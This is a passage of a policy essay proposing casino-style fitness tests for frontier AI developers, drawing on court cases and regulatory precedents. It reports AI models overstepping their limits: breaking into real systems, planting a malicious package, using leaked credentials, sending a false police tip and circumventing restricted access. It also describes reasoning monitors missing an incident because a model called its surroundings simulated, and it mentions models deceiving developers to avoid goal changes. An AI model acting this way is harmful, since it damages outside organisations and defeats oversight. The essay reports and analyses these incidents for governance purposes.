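Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" when he ordered agencies to drop it, and Hegseth promised a move to a "more patriotic service". At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when Lin asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

The two courts disagree about whether the designations were punishment for speech. Whether or not they were, the appeals court's reading creates a danger. If the reason for a supplier's conduct does not matter, an official with a sincere concern and one with a grudge can apply the same test to the same facts. Casino law is even vaguer on paper, since "good repute" and "integrity" could mean almost anything to a hostile minister. The Australian findings did not look political, mostly because of the evidence, such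 as false invoices, hidden tax deductions and altered documents.

Casino regulators also treat candour as a sign of good character, and Crown's worst offences involved concealment. Anthropic openly told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow, and Michael held its public statements against it in his memo. If companies can fail a fitness test for disagreeing with the government, they and their staff will become more guarded about what they tell it. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could chill professional debate about AI risks. Losing that candour would be a serious problem for a regulator, because the casino cases suggest that regulators fail most often for lack of information.

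### Would a statute cure this?

A statute would not be enough by itself, since officials relied on statutes in both disputes. The law in Lin's case required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He declared that none was, but Lin found nothing in the record about what alternatives he had considered. Anthropic argues that the 2018 law entitled it to notice and a chance to respond, but the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's decision to act immediately on national security grounds. Any licensing law would probably contain a similar emergency exception.

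A good statute could still prevent much of what went wrong. Khan notes that American agencies must normally consult the public and give reasons before changing binding rules, which would have exposed the secret criteria for Mythos and GPT-5.6 to criticism. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model and penalties that do not depend on "political whims". After the June order, Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

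Publishing rules would have done less for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, where the definitions were already public and judges disagreed about them. Three other protections would probably have mattered more:

- someone with no stake in the dispute decides whether the company is fit
- the company sees the evidence and can answer it before the decision takes effect, except under a short emergency order that lapses without a judge's approval
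- the law bars officials from counting public criticism, or a refusal to sell to the government, as evidence of unfitness

The last rule would still leave a regulator free to consider proven lies.

A licensing law would also make a biased decision more damaging. Anthropic said the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it could still sell Claude to customers with no government work. A developer that lost its licence could not legally build frontier models. Connor advised that an independent regulator, not a minister, should decide on casino licences. That advice would matter even more for AI developers, because the government may want to use their models in war.

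## What a fitness test for an AI developer would examine

A law that simply let officials refuse a licence to an AI company of bad character would be easy to abuse, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Casino laws limit that risk by listing what the regulator must consider, and a licensing law for AI developers could do the same. None of the main proposals of 2026 contains such a list. The criteria below are mostly extrapolated from what went wrong at the casino companies, although Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and others have suggested parts of them.

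| What the regulator would examine | Casino failure behind it | Closest proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candour with officials | Crown reworded a warning about China before showing it to Victoria's regulator | Penalties for false statements, in several plans |
| Whether safety promises survive commercial pressure | Star's staff logged conversations with gamblers that never took place | ARI's permanent examiners |
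| Owners and partners with influence | James Packer steered Crown after leaving its board | The FRONTIER Act's list of owners, without any vetting |
| Executives responsible for safety | Crown's compliance officer for money laundering blocked a review of the accounts | ARI's named officer |
| Finances | Star ran short of money for its reforms | None |
| Record against stated norms | Crown breached almost all of Finkelstein's six norms | ARI's minimum standards, which can never fall |

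### Candour

Casino regulators failed most often because they lacked information, so candour probably matters more than the other criteria. An AI regulator would compare what the company had told officials with its own records from the time. It would also check how quickly the company reported bad news and whether it corrected statements that turned out to be wrong. Two Crown executives gave Victoria's investigators inaccurate answers in 2018 and never corrected them.

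A test like this can easily punish the wrong companies, because a developer that searches hard for its own failures and reports them will have a longer list of failures than one that does not look. The regulator should therefore count a prompt report in the company's favour, as Victoria's regulator did when Crown reported that some gamblers could play past their limits. A developer may have good security reasons not to publish how its safeguards work, but these do not justify hiding them from an inspector who is bound to secrecy.

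### Promises under commercial pressure

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models and what they will do if a test finds a danger. ARI wants examiners to check that a company follows its framework. Unlike the main AI proposals, a fitness test would also examine why the company did or did not follow it, because Finkelstein traced much of Crown's misconduct to putting profit first.

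An inspector could check individual promises against the company's records. For each recent release, the records should show when the testers received the model, whether they finished, who asked for more time and what the managers decided. The inspector could also examine how the company pays its staff. If engineers earn bonuses for launching on time and nobody is penalized for skipping a test, the company will probably break its framework when following it would delay a launch.

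The inspector would also check what evidence the company's controls rely on. Crown's staff looked for money laundering in a database where cashiers had already merged the suspicious deposits, rather than in the bank statements. An AI developer can make a similar mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring systems would have caught several incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as evidence that nobody would be harmed. Other monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

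### Owners, partners and founders

Some of an AI developer's associates, in the casino-law sense, might own few or no shares. A cloud provider could stop a developer's work by withholding computing power, and a large investor could press for an early release in return for more money. To find out what each of these parties could make the developer do, the regulator would need to read contracts and messages as well as the share register, because Packer influenced Crown partly through a services agreement and private reports from executives.

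Control by a founder also raises the question of succession. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit structure, and the case went to trial in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that Musk had wanted complete control of a proposed for-profit arm in 2017. When his co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Altman said, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was Musk's opponent in the case, but a regulator could reasonably ask any founder who controls a frontier developer the same question. Musk's own AI company, xAI, has since become part of SpaceX. Under a rule like the one Bergin proposed for casinos, that change of ownership would have needed a regulator's prior approval.

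### Executives and money

ARI wants each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Crown shows why naming an officer is not enough. Its compliance officer, Joshua Preston, was also a senior lawyer, which may help explain why he put legal privilege ahead of a review of the accounts. An AI regulator would therefore check that the named officer can delay a release, can go straight to the board and has no other role that conflicts with this one.

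Licensing every AI researcher, as New Jersey does with senior casino employees, would be slow and would give officials power over people who might want to criticise them. Vetting the chief executive, whoever approves releases, and the heads of safety and security would probably be enough.

The financial test would need more adjustment, because a young AI developer may lose money for years while its investors support it. Requiring a reserve would make more sense than requiring profits. The reserve should be large enough to pay the safety staff, monitor the models and guard their weights for perhaps a year after other funding stopped. As with casinos, the regulator would also want to know where the money came from, since an investor might be after the technology itself.

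### A record to judge

The best evidence of an operating developer's fitness is what it has done. Finkelstein's six norms would need little change. For example, deterring crime inside the casino would become preventing criminals from using the models, and minimising gambling harm would become minimising harm from the models, including during testing.

Developers have also begun to sign up to norms themselves. In September 2026 the heads of the main American companies signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves, which he described as "morally binding". In December several leading developers agreed to ten principles for responsible development, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft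 and Nvidia among the signatories. These promises have no legal force, but a licensing law could make breaking them count as evidence of unfitness.

A company can rewrite its own promises. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic changed its dangerous-capability threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

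Changing a threshold does not break a promise, and the old wording may have been too broad to be useful. But the change is convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot tell whether convenience was part of the reason. Drafts, board papers and messages from the time would show who proposed the change and whether the company already thought a model was close to the old threshold. ARI's plan would stop a developer from dropping below a minimum set by government, but not necessarily from giving up a stricter promise.

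### What public evidence shows about three developers

OpenAI faces the most direct complaint about candour. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned five days later after employees protested. At the 2026 trial, former directors said they had removed him over a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight.

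Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific account. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. Asked in testimony whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". Altman told the court he believed he was completely trustworthy but accepted that people he had done business with had called him deceptive. OpenAI said the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor.

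If Murati is right, the head of a frontier developer gave a colleague false information about a safety check, which a fitness test would have to take seriously. But Murati now runs a rival company. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati also testified to wanting Altman to stay as chief executive and pressing the directors for a fuller justification. The court resolved none of this. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even a full verdict would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, not whether Altman had misled the board.

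A regulator could probably settle Murati's allegation with the model's approval record, the messages between the two executives and the lawyers' actual advice. Legal privilege would normally protect the advice, so the regulator would need a right to see privileged documents, like the one Victoria gave its Special Manager.

In the same trial, a witness named Campbell testified that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. Campbell did not consider the model a huge risk but said OpenAI needed to set strong precedents, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft, a co-defendant, welcomed the dismissal of the claims against it in a statement to Fortune that did not mention the release. The episode is a reason to treat partners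 as associates, because a developer's safety board cannot protect the public from a model that a partner releases before the board reviews it. The testimony does not establish who was at fault. The contract and emails between the companies would show whether Microsoft knew the review was unfinished and whether OpenAI had agreed to the launch.

Anthropic's record looks different because most of the evidence comes from the company itself. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5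 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database.

Six weeks later Anthropic corrected its first account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models thought they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

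Correcting the account in public is the opposite of what Crown did. But the company analyzed its own records and decided what to publish. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to staff who may share confidential information. That is much more access than Crown gave Grant Thornton, which could look at only two accounts.

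Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, found one other set of failures. It reported in August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards that protect public versions. These results are strong evidence about the model but only weak evidence about whether Anthropic is honest.

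The false police tip raises a better question about candour. On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a message through a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the message as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

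Anthropic took 72 days to find the message, which reflects on its monitoring, and another nine to report it, which reflects on its candour. Nine days is not a scandalous delay for a message that no detective saw, and the company was reviewing other cases at the time. Two days after telling the police, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also described models working around paid or restricted access to data. The company judged the effects minimal and said it had notified each government agency involved. Internal messages would show whether anyone had known earlier or argued against telling the police.

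Anthropic was less open with its customers. Its Fable 5 model, released in June, contained restrictions that users could not see, and the company reversed this after criticism. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), it said invisible safeguards had let it "ship quickly with very few false positives" but were "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reports that the company will still weaken or refuse some requests, partly to keep foreign adversaries from improving their own AI. Nobody has shown that Anthropic hid the restrictions from officials, so the episode is better evidence of how it behaves when in a hurry than of its candour with a regulator.

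Ranking the three companies on this evidence would be a mistake. Anthropic's list is the longest largely because it publishes reports about itself, while much of the evidence about OpenAI and Microsoft became public because a rival took them to court. A developer that published little and had not been sued would look cleaner than any of them. When OpenAI's lawyers asked, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called this a "speculative opinion". That opinion might justify asking xAI for its records, but a regulator could not fairly give it any other weight. A fair test would require the same records from every developer.

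### A regulator that could find out

Xavier Connor, who advised Victoria on casinos in the 1980s, wanted a team of lawyers, accountants, auditors and investigators with its own office in the casino. Finkelstein's Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence found it unclear whether the state's inspectors had ever done all that Connor intended. It recommended giving inspectors unrestricted access to every part of the casino, its surveillance equipment and its books, and making it an offence to interfere with the inspectors.

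At an AI company, the equivalent would be access to test results, release approvals, incident reports, internal messages and transcripts of what models did. There are far too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic's widest search for incidents covered about 481 million, of which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. An inspector would also have to use AI to search them, and should choose the model and write the search, because a developer's own model might share the blind spots of the models it was checking.

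Outside access can also help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic came across the transcripts that led to the fourth incident while collecting material for METR. Similarly, Crown found many of its China documents only when shareholders sued.

Twenty inspectors at each of the five or so frontier developers would come to about 100 people. Victoria's gambling and liquor regulators together had almost three times as many in 2012. To make hiring easier, ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It also proposes examinations whenever an incident report or a whistleblower gives cause, even without notice of a new release or a review date.

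Whistleblowers would need more than protection from dismissal. A licence could require that no contract, including settlements like those Crown's former China staff signed, prevents current or former employees from speaking to the regulator. Anthropic has allowed its staff to speak to METR for eight weeks, and this condition would make that kind of permission permanent.

Executives would answer the regulator's questions under oath, as Finkelstein recommended for casinos. Sworn testimony has already produced more detail about OpenAI than the board's short 2023 statement did. But Musk's lawyers chose the questions for his purposes. A regulator would have asked which model was involved and whether OpenAI released it.

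The developer would pay for outside experts, and the regulator would choose them and set their terms. Anthropic chose METR and agreed with it on an initial eight weeks, although the company says METR can have as much time as it needs. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but is not required to, and it has not asked for one, according to The Next Web. ARI would let each developer pick its own verifier at first, alongside government examiners, and would have the government assign a second verifier later.

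Fines would have to be much larger than current proposals allow. Victoria's new maximum equals about 6 per cent of what gamblers lost at Crown Melbourne in 2018–19. The same share of Anthropic's yearly revenue would be nearly US$3.9 billion. At US$1 million a day, the usual maximum in the FRONTIER Act, fines would take more than ten years to reach that amount. A percentage of revenue is therefore a better basis than a fixed sum. A fine set this way could still cripple a developer that spends more than it earns, as large fines threatened to do to Star, so the regulator should be able to direct part of the money into safety work at the company.

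### From conditions to cancellation

Australian regulators had few options between a small fine and closing a casino until Finkelstein suggested more. An AI regulator would need a range of measures from the start, because a company will not believe a threat that is out of proportion to what it did. The graduated measures below are adapted from the casino remedies. They could operate alongside the emergency powers to stop a dangerous model in ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act.

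| Step | When to use it | Casino precedent | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Isolated failures, reported promptly | Massachusetts's monitor for Wynn Resorts | Deadlines for repairs, an outside expert, faster incident reports |
| Fines | Repeated or careless breaches | Crown's A$250 million in Victoria | A share of revenue, some of it spent on safety |
| Removing a person or partner | Dishonesty or harmful influence by someone identifiable | The Perlman brothers in New Jersey | New leaders, a forced sale of shares or a changed contract |
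| No expansion | Doubts about the whole company | Crown Sydney's unopened casino | No larger training runs or more capable releases |
| Special manager | The company is unfit but may recover | Crown Melbourne | An official with power over the board, for a fixed term |
| Cancellation | Reform has failed or the company has concealed serious danger | None | Another organisation takes over the models |

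The steps need not come in order. A developer that hid evidence of a serious danger might deserve a special manager immediately, even if it had no earlier breaches.

At an AI company, a special manager could direct the board to do things such as:

- hold back a release, or stop using a model inside the company, until specified tests are complete
- disconnect test systems from the internet
- move staff and computing power to safety monitoring
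- give inspectors complete transcripts and incident records
- keep a particular executive out of decisions about releases
- refuse a partner early access to a model

Given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the law should also bar the manager from making a company sell to the government, weaken its safeguards for an official customer or change what its models say about politics. Finkelstein would have let Victoria's regulator appoint a special manager on reasonable suspicion of a serious breach, or whenever the minister directed it to. That would make it too easy to appoint a manager to a company that the government may want to punish. An AI law should give the minister no role in the appointment and require a judge to approve it within days.

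Finkelstein required the manager to have knowledge or experience of industry, commerce, law or public administration, and allowed a firm to hold the post. For an AI developer, a firm or a small team that includes engineers would probably work better than one senior lawyer, who would depend on the company's staff to explain what they were doing. Star's manager did not prevent failures in its financial crime controls, and a model's failures are harder to detect.

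A harder problem is that AI developers can release new models faster than they can change their culture, which experts told Adam Bell takes three to five years. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 between June and September 2026, so a special manager with a two-year term might supervise several generations of models, each more capable than the last. By the time the regulator judged the company, it could be much more powerful than when the manager arrived. Banning larger training runs during the manager's term would prevent this and give the company a strong reason to reform quickly.

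Under the same rule that applied to Crown Melbourne, the licence would end at the close of the manager's term unless the regulator was clearly satisfied with the company. This threat would be credible only if someone was ready to serve the developer's customers and guard its model files on the day the licence ended. Victoria made Crown pay for a contingency plan, and an AI regulator could require every developer to fund a similar one when it first received a licence.

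## Where the comparison with casinos fails

The case for testing an AI developer's fitness draws heavily on the example of casinos, but AI developers differ from casinos in what can go wrong, how quickly it can happen and what a government can do about it. Some of these differences are large enough to rule out remedies that worked on Crown.

### Honest companies can build dangerous systems

A casino does harm mostly through what its managers do or tolerate, but a frontier model can be dangerous even if everyone who built it is honest. A regulator could have found Anthropic candid, and the company's Claude models would still have broken into outside organisations' systems.

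The public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the dangers of frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect this to continue for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more outside testers. They also warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. Other dangers come from a company's conduct. It might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to spot an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want rules that apply to the company, although they take no position on what the rules should require and do not propose a test of character.

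The objection shows that a fitness test cannot replace tests of models. Casino law did not use it as a replacement either. The company's character would matter less if officials could one day measure the risks without its help.

### Disputed standards

When Finkelstein judged Crown, there was wide agreement that a casino should not launder money, evade tax or let someone gamble for 24 hours without a break. AI researchers agree on much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested". For example, models in some experiments seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but experts dispute whether this predicts how models will behave in ordinary use. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that anyone will ever perfectly solve the problems of controlling AI.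 A regulator cannot fairly call a company incompetent at safety work if it cannot say what competent safety work looks like.

Casino rules were less settled than they now seem. Victoria's 1991 Act did not expressly mention problem gambling, but thirty years later Finkelstein thought Crown's handling of it was perhaps the most damning part of the company's record. Crown's false hotel bills and hidden tax deductions were plainly dishonest whatever one thought about gambling harm. An AI regulator could similarly establish that a developer had skipped a promised test, or misreported the result, without deciding whether the test was any good.

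So the objection holds, at least for now, against much of the competence half of a suitability test, but not against the honesty half. Disagreement among experts also adds a risk of political misuse, because officials can then more easily mistake a technical disagreement for bad character.

Ball also worries that lawyers, teachers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could lobby a central AI regulator for rules that slow the technology down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review what an AI produces. Ball would instead have the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The casino cases give some reason to doubt that this would work, since Crown's reviews were narrow when it chose the reviewer. A developer with something to hide also might not volunteer.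 But the risk of lobbying is a good reason to keep a licence's conditions few, because a regulator that can only assess whether a company has been honest and kept its safety commitments can do little to protect a profession from competition.

### Companies that can move and models that spread

Crown could not move its Melbourne casino to another state, but an AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. Its foreign rivals may never come under the licensing law. New techniques also spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. By the time Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper ten months later, nearly every other frontier developer had reproduced the approach, including DeepSeek in China. So a strict licence in one country might delay a dangerous method there, but developers elsewhere might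 soon use it anyway.

A developer still needs computing power and customers, which are harder to move than a head office. Ball points out that advanced chips are physical goods, and among the most difficult to manufacture, so governments can track them more easily than software. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how licensing could begin with the data centre, followed by a licence to train a model there and another to release it. A country with a large market can also require a licence to sell to its residents. MGM kept its partner in Macau because Macau was worth more to it than New Jersey, and a small country would probably be in New Jersey's position. The United States would have far more leverage over developers whose staff, data centres and customers are largely American.

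Avoiding regulation through corporate restructuring would be easier to prevent than an actual move. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a developer that divides its research spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold for regulation. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the division would be obvious.

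Closing a casino ends the gambling there, but cancelling a developer's licence has no effect on copies of a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are already public. Anyone can copy those weights, and Ball notes that users can often strip out the safeguards with very little computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest firms may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They recommend heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that limits on possessing powerful models would work for long without international coordination. A licence can therefore govern a few leading companies before they release a model, and it is worth having only while those companies are well ahead of everyone else.

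### A business that depends on its researchers

When Victoria put a Special Manager over Crown, the dealers and hotel staff had little reason to leave, and the tables kept earning money. But much of a frontier developer's value lies in researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Employee protests helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and five of the six directors lost their seats, as Smith noted soon afterwards. Researchers who can overturn their board's decision could probably also defeat an official who directs the board.

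How much this matters depends on what the official is there to do. Victoria wanted Crown to go on operating, so a mass resignation would have been a failure. At an AI developer, the priorities would be to keep the existing models secure and monitored, and to stop the company from building a more powerful one until it was fit to do so. If researchers left, the next model would take longer, which the regulator might not mind. But the safety and security staff might leave too, and the researchers might take their knowledge to a more careless company. A reserve fund could pay the safety staff to stay. Preventing the researchers from changing jobs would be much harder to justify, although a licensing law would apply to any domestic competitor that hired them.

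A special manager is therefore a weaker remedy for an AI developer than it was for Crown. The manager could act as a caretaker, but probably could not count on handing back a company as strong as it was when the regulator found it unfit.

### National security and closure

Victoria hesitated to close a casino partly because of its jobs and tax revenue. The stakes would be higher for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. They also list America's lead over authoritarian rivals among the uncertainties that good rules depend on. A government that feared losing that lead would be slow to stop its best developer. The developer would know this, as Star's executives probably knew that New South Wales did not want their company to fail.

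Melbourne has one casino, while the United States has about five frontier developers, so the US government could lose one and still have others. The Trump administration took that risk in 2026 with an export order against Anthropic. But the order did not last long, and rivals are a poor substitute for a company well ahead of them.

On balance the objection is right about cancellation, which would be even harder to threaten credibly than it was in Australia. It is weaker against partial restrictions. In 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator barred Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, from moving nuclear fuel or loading it into reactors at another plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but left TEPCO in charge of the site, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. A ban on larger training runs would similarly leave in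 place the models that customers and the military already rely on. It would still reduce the country's future lead, so a government in a close race might refuse to impose even that.

### Inquiries that outlast the models

Suitability inquiries can take much longer than an AI developer takes to replace a model. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with its successor in about three months, while Bergin took about 18 months to report on Crown and Victoria's regulator spent more than three years on the China arrests. Cases against individuals can be slower still. Jes Staley, a former chief executive of the bank Barclays, approved a letter to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), dated 8 October 2019, that misdescribed his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein (FCA final notice, 2025). Staley challenged the resulting ban from senior roles, and the FCA could not make it final until July 2025, after a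 tribunal had upheld it (FCA, *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*, 2025).

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that companies change much more slowly than their models. If managers conceal a failed test, that is still relevant two years later if they are still in charge, even though nobody uses the model any more. They also suggest that developers report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision, so that nobody has to define what counts as a new model. Their reply answers the objection that an inquiry's findings would be out of date, but the company could still build something much more dangerous while the inquiry was under way.

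American nuclear law lets the regulator order a shutdown before holding hearings when public safety requires it, but obliges the regulator to lift the order once it has resolved the concerns behind it. After the 1979 accident at one of the two Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the undamaged reactor to stay shut, gave its reasons five weeks later and held hearings after that. An AI regulator could stop larger training runs on the same basis. But the Commission's review took far longer than it had expected, and the reactor stayed shut for six years. A pause of that length would put an AI developer out of business, so any interim order would need a short time limit, conditions stated in advance and a judge's approval to extend it.

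### Nuclear operators and bank managers

Nuclear regulation is closer to AI than casino regulation is in the scale of the accidents it is meant to prevent, and it judges the operator as well as the plant. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order, CLI-85-09* (1985), the commissioners judged character by candour, truthfulness, willingness to obey the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. At Three Mile Island, staff had cheated in licensing exams, and the previous operating company had been convicted over leak tests at the damaged reactor. The commissioners nevertheless allowed a restart after more than 155 days of hearings, with two disputes about management still open. They did so because a new company now ran the plant, eight of its twelve senior employees had joined since the accident, and the training department had grown from 7 people to 55. Japan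 found TEPCO eligible to run reactors in 2017, but imposed the 2021 order after security failures that included the misuse of an ID card. It lifted the order and confirmed TEPCO's eligibility in December 2023, after inspections that the industry body JAIF puts at 4,268 hours, or roughly a year's work for two inspectors. The regulator's chairman said, "We are only at the starting line". Nuclear regulators have therefore forgiven unfit operators too, but the reactors stayed off while they decided, even though TEPCO wanted to restart its plant because of high operating costs, according to DW's *Japan allows world's biggest nuclear plant to restart* (2023).

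Banks also resemble AI developers in that their products change quickly and their staff and business cross borders. Since 2016 British regulators have had to approve a bank's most senior managers as "fit and proper", and each manager must have a written list of responsibilities. The bank itself certifies less senior staff every year. About 95 per cent of firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, that the system had improved behaviour, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), though firms may have been reluctant to tell their supervisor otherwise. Only a handful of about 80,000 senior managers have faced enforcement, and just 96 of more than 15,000 misconduct reports over three years concerned bosses, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*. These low numbers could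 mean that the managers behave well or that firms do not report them. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the regulators accept that the rules have been better at deterring misconduct than at producing penalties. Several respondents to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) called the annual certificate a formality. The government plans to remove it from statute and let banks appoint some senior managers without prior approval. The bill was before the House of Lords in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

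The nuclear model suits the power to stop dangerous work, and the banking model suits the choice of whom to vet. The certificates are a reason not to extend vetting far down the company, where it can become paperwork. Neither model solves the problem of mobility. A reactor is as fixed in place as a casino, and several financial firms told the Treasury that Britain's rules on personal accountability deter foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Those firms had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted lighter rules, but deterring candidates could do more harm in AI, where developers compete for a much smaller pool of people.

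### The casino lessons that still apply

The lessons from the casino cases about getting information hold up best. An AI regulator could question a developer's executives under oath, choose the outside experts, keep its own inspectors inside the company and require the developer to report bad news without being asked. These powers do not require agreement on how safe a model should be, and they would still be useful if researchers resigned or closing the company was unthinkable. They also let a regulator learn of events as they happen, instead of years later at an inquiry.

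Victoria's rule that Crown would lose its licence unless the regulator was clearly satisfied could apply more narrowly to AI developers, covering only permission for larger training runs. A threat to a developer's whole business would be hard to believe. If the permission lapsed because the regulator was late, customers would keep the models they had. The delay would still harm the company, so the government would need to fund the regulator properly and give the company a quick way to challenge a missed deadline.

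A change of owner would be harder to arrange for a frontier AI developer than for a casino. Blackstone could buy Crown because plenty of investors understand hotels and casinos. Few could afford a frontier AI developer, and some of the likeliest buyers would be its rivals or its cloud providers. A forced sale might therefore remove an unfit owner but give a competitor more power.
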